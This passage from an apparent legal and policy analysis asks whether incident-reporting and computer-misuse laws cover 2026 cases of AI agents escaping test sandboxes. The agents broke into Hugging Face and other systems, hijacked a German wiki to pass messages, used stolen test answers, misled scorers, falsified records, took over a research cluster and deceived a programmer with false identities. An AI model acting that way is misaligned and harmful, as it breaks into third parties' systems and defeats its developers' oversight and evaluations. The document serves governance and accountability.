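- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
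- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Both states also require large developers to send summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about a dangerous model long before its release. But the summaries are confidential, and they cover only what the developer has assessed. California's law authorises officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but its sharing clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)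 Act* allows state officials to share both.

### Would the 2026 incidents have counted?

No one appears to have been physically hurt in the OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI incidents, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category in the state laws could apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied that category to OpenAI. They thought the models might have deceived their developer by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They considered the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the harm was limited and fell far short of mass injury. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

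In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Outside investigators' later findings about misled scorers and falsified records make deception easier to establish. The evidence on catastrophic risk is also stronger now, since hundreds of agents had cooperated in the attack and some later took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. The case that OpenAI had to report is therefore stronger than it seemed in July, but it is still uncertain.

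The exclusion in California's AI law covers evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly in giving the simpler explanation that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If the law excluded every evaluation, developers would never have to report anything a model did during one.

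Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well. Its models attacked outsiders, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no sign that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest. Based on those findings, the models did not use deception to subvert the company's controls. METR's investigation could change this assessment.

AISI's case shows how oddly narrow the category is. Mythos 5 used false identities against a real programmer, which was probably the clearest deception of a person in any of the three cases. But the law covers only deception "against the frontier developer", and the programmer had no connection to Anthropic. AISI has no duty under either state law because it did not train the models. Anthropic and OpenAI could have one, since developers must report qualifying incidents involving their models even if someone else ran the test.

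European law may fit the incidents better. Breaking into Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code does not require proof that the model was deceptive. But the Code may not have covered the model. HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* notes an exception for models used only in research or testing before release, which could exclude OpenAI's research model. Sol's status depends on whether OpenAI had placed it on the European market by 11 July, two weeks after its limited launch. The same issue arises for Anthropic's models. AISI's incident is less likely to qualify because the worst attempts failed.

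Another OpenAI incident did lead to a European report. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the European Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay. The filing suggests OpenAI thought it at least might have a duty to report, but according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

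### What a report would have told officials

OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face on 20 July. If all three rules had applied from that date, OpenAI would have had to report to New York by 23 July, under the European Code by 25 July and to California by 4 August. It made its role public on 21 July, so the deadlines would have made little difference. Anthropic published its findings a week after it began its review.

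The content of a report could have mattered more. California law requires the reporting form to cover only four things: the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's first public announcement contained more than that but left out the warnings from May and June. A report that met the legal minimum could have left them out too.

Arnold and Llerena listed questions that officials would need answered, including how well the developer had secured the sandbox, what instructions the models received and whether anything similar had happened before. By asking the last question, officials would have learned of the message board and the June alert. Arnold and Llerena argued that authorities need to be able to specify what a report contains and investigate serious cases to get reliable answers. They also suggested a short initial notice followed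 by a fuller report, so that paperwork doesn't distract staff still trying to stop an attack.

None of these reporting rules requires a developer to tell the organisation its model attacked. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, pointed out that the party that caused the harm holds the main evidence and may not examine that evidence until something else prompts it to. Some of Anthropic's victims learned of the intrusions only months later. A contract can require a developer and its evaluator to notify each other, but a company whose name happens to match a fictional target has no contract with either. Data breach laws may require the victim to notify its own customers, but it can't notify them of a breach it doesn't know about.

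### Who is liable for an intrusion

In computer misuse law, authorisation comes from whoever has the right to control access to a computer. OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own practice targets but not on Hugging Face's servers. The agents' access was therefore unauthorised, however they interpreted the test. Intent is harder to establish, because the law requires it of a person or a company and no employee had chosen to attack Hugging Face.

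The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) stressed that liability requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* similarly noted that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, saw a possible way round this difficulty. One provision of the CFAA applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness roughly means ignoring a serious risk one knows about. A prosecutor could argue that a developer was reckless if it deliberately disabled a very capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software and left it with even a restricted route to the internet.

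Under the provision they quote, recklessness applies to the damage, but the access itself must still be intentional, which is a problem for this theory. The two precedents they cite do not clearly solve it. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris had released a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its agents in. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote update that had caused unintended damage to a car, but Porsche had meant to access the car.

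A prosecutor would therefore have to persuade a court that deploying the agents counts as intentionally accessing the systems they later broke into. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that no court had yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

If a court accepted that step, the case for recklessness would differ among the three organisations. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after responders had seen agents misuse a shared service. That could be evidence that it knew of the risk, although its leaders did not understand the earlier signs. Anthropic believed that its environments had no internet connection, so its mistake looks more like carelessness. AISI knew that its agents were online, and OpenAI had already disclosed its incident, but AISI's case involved little damage, as far as is known, and could also raise questions of British law.

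In Britain, the basic offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubted that OpenAI's conduct would meet that test. It identified a possible gap in the law, because it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that goes on to cause harm is an offence. Section 3 covers reckless damage to the operation of a computer, but only if the accused knows that the act is unauthorised. A tester who believes that the agents are attacking only a simulation may not know this.

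Victims can also sue. The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation bring a civil claim, but they must first establish the violation, which raises the problem of intent again. A negligence claim would avoid that problem, because the victim would argue that the tester failed to take reasonable care. New York's RAISE Act does not let victims sue over violations of the Act, but leaves their rights under other laws intact.

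The June executive order told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues warned that companies might therefore face legal risks they had not faced a few months earlier. The order may make prosecution more likely, but it did not change the CFAA, and prosecutors must still prove intent.

Mishcon de Reya said that any organisation that repeats OpenAI's mistake may find it harder to argue in court that the accident was unforeseeable, because the attack is now so widely known. Cohen and colleagues advised companies to record, before a test, what the risks are, how they will contain the model and who approved the reduced safeguards. This record could help a careful company defend itself against a claim of recklessness, but it could also give investigators a named person to question.

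### Official and legislative responses

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it stopped its test, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. These contacts do not show that prosecutors intend to bring charges.

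The incidents also changed the debate about California's law. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that the law was strong but the work was not finished. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener called the law's failure to cover the OpenAI incident a mistake. By then OpenAI had publicly asked California to strengthen the law, a request that The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presented as a reversal.

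OpenAI's support is useful, but it doesn't settle what the law should say. A company that already runs expensive monitoring might benefit if its competitors had to do the same. Arnold and Llerena noted that under voluntary reporting, developers that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Stricter reporting rules would also end that disadvantage for a company that is more open than its competitors.

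By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This review may miss the main problem, because the law does not require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York has already copied the incident definition, and Arnold and Llerena found the same wording in Illinois's SB 315.

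Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring developers to report events from which officials would learn something important about risk, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model under test accesses, or tries to access, a computer or account outside its authorised scope. This rule would also have covered all three cases, and developers could apply it without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. It would produce many reports of trivial attempts, so legislators might require prompt notice only when the model reaches a real outside system and let developers report the rest in periodic summaries.

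### The decision to remove safeguards

None of the American or European rules described here specifies who may switch off a model's safeguards for a test, or what must be in place first. The executive order covers access before release, the reporting laws cover certain incidents, and computer misuse law applies once a model has reached someone else's system. Regulators may learn about a dangerous test only after it has gone wrong, and often only if the developer chooses to tell them.

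California's SB 53 comes closest to filling this gap. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A developer could use that framework to state who approves a test with safeguards removed and how staff must verify beforehand that the test is isolated. Breaking those rules would then violate state law as well as company policy. In New York, a developer that does not follow its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But neither state requires the framework to include rules about removing safeguards, so a developer could avoid this liability by leaving them out.

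These laws also apply to developers, not outside evaluators, so a framework that binds Anthropic does not directly bind Irregular or AISI. Anthropic partly fills this gap by setting contractual conditions for its partners. A law could instead place the duty on whoever runs the test, since that organisation controls the connection.

New York may be able to improve its rules sooner than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules. That office might be able to require more detail about internal tests, but expanding the definition of a reportable incident would probably take new legislation, because the definition is written into the Act.
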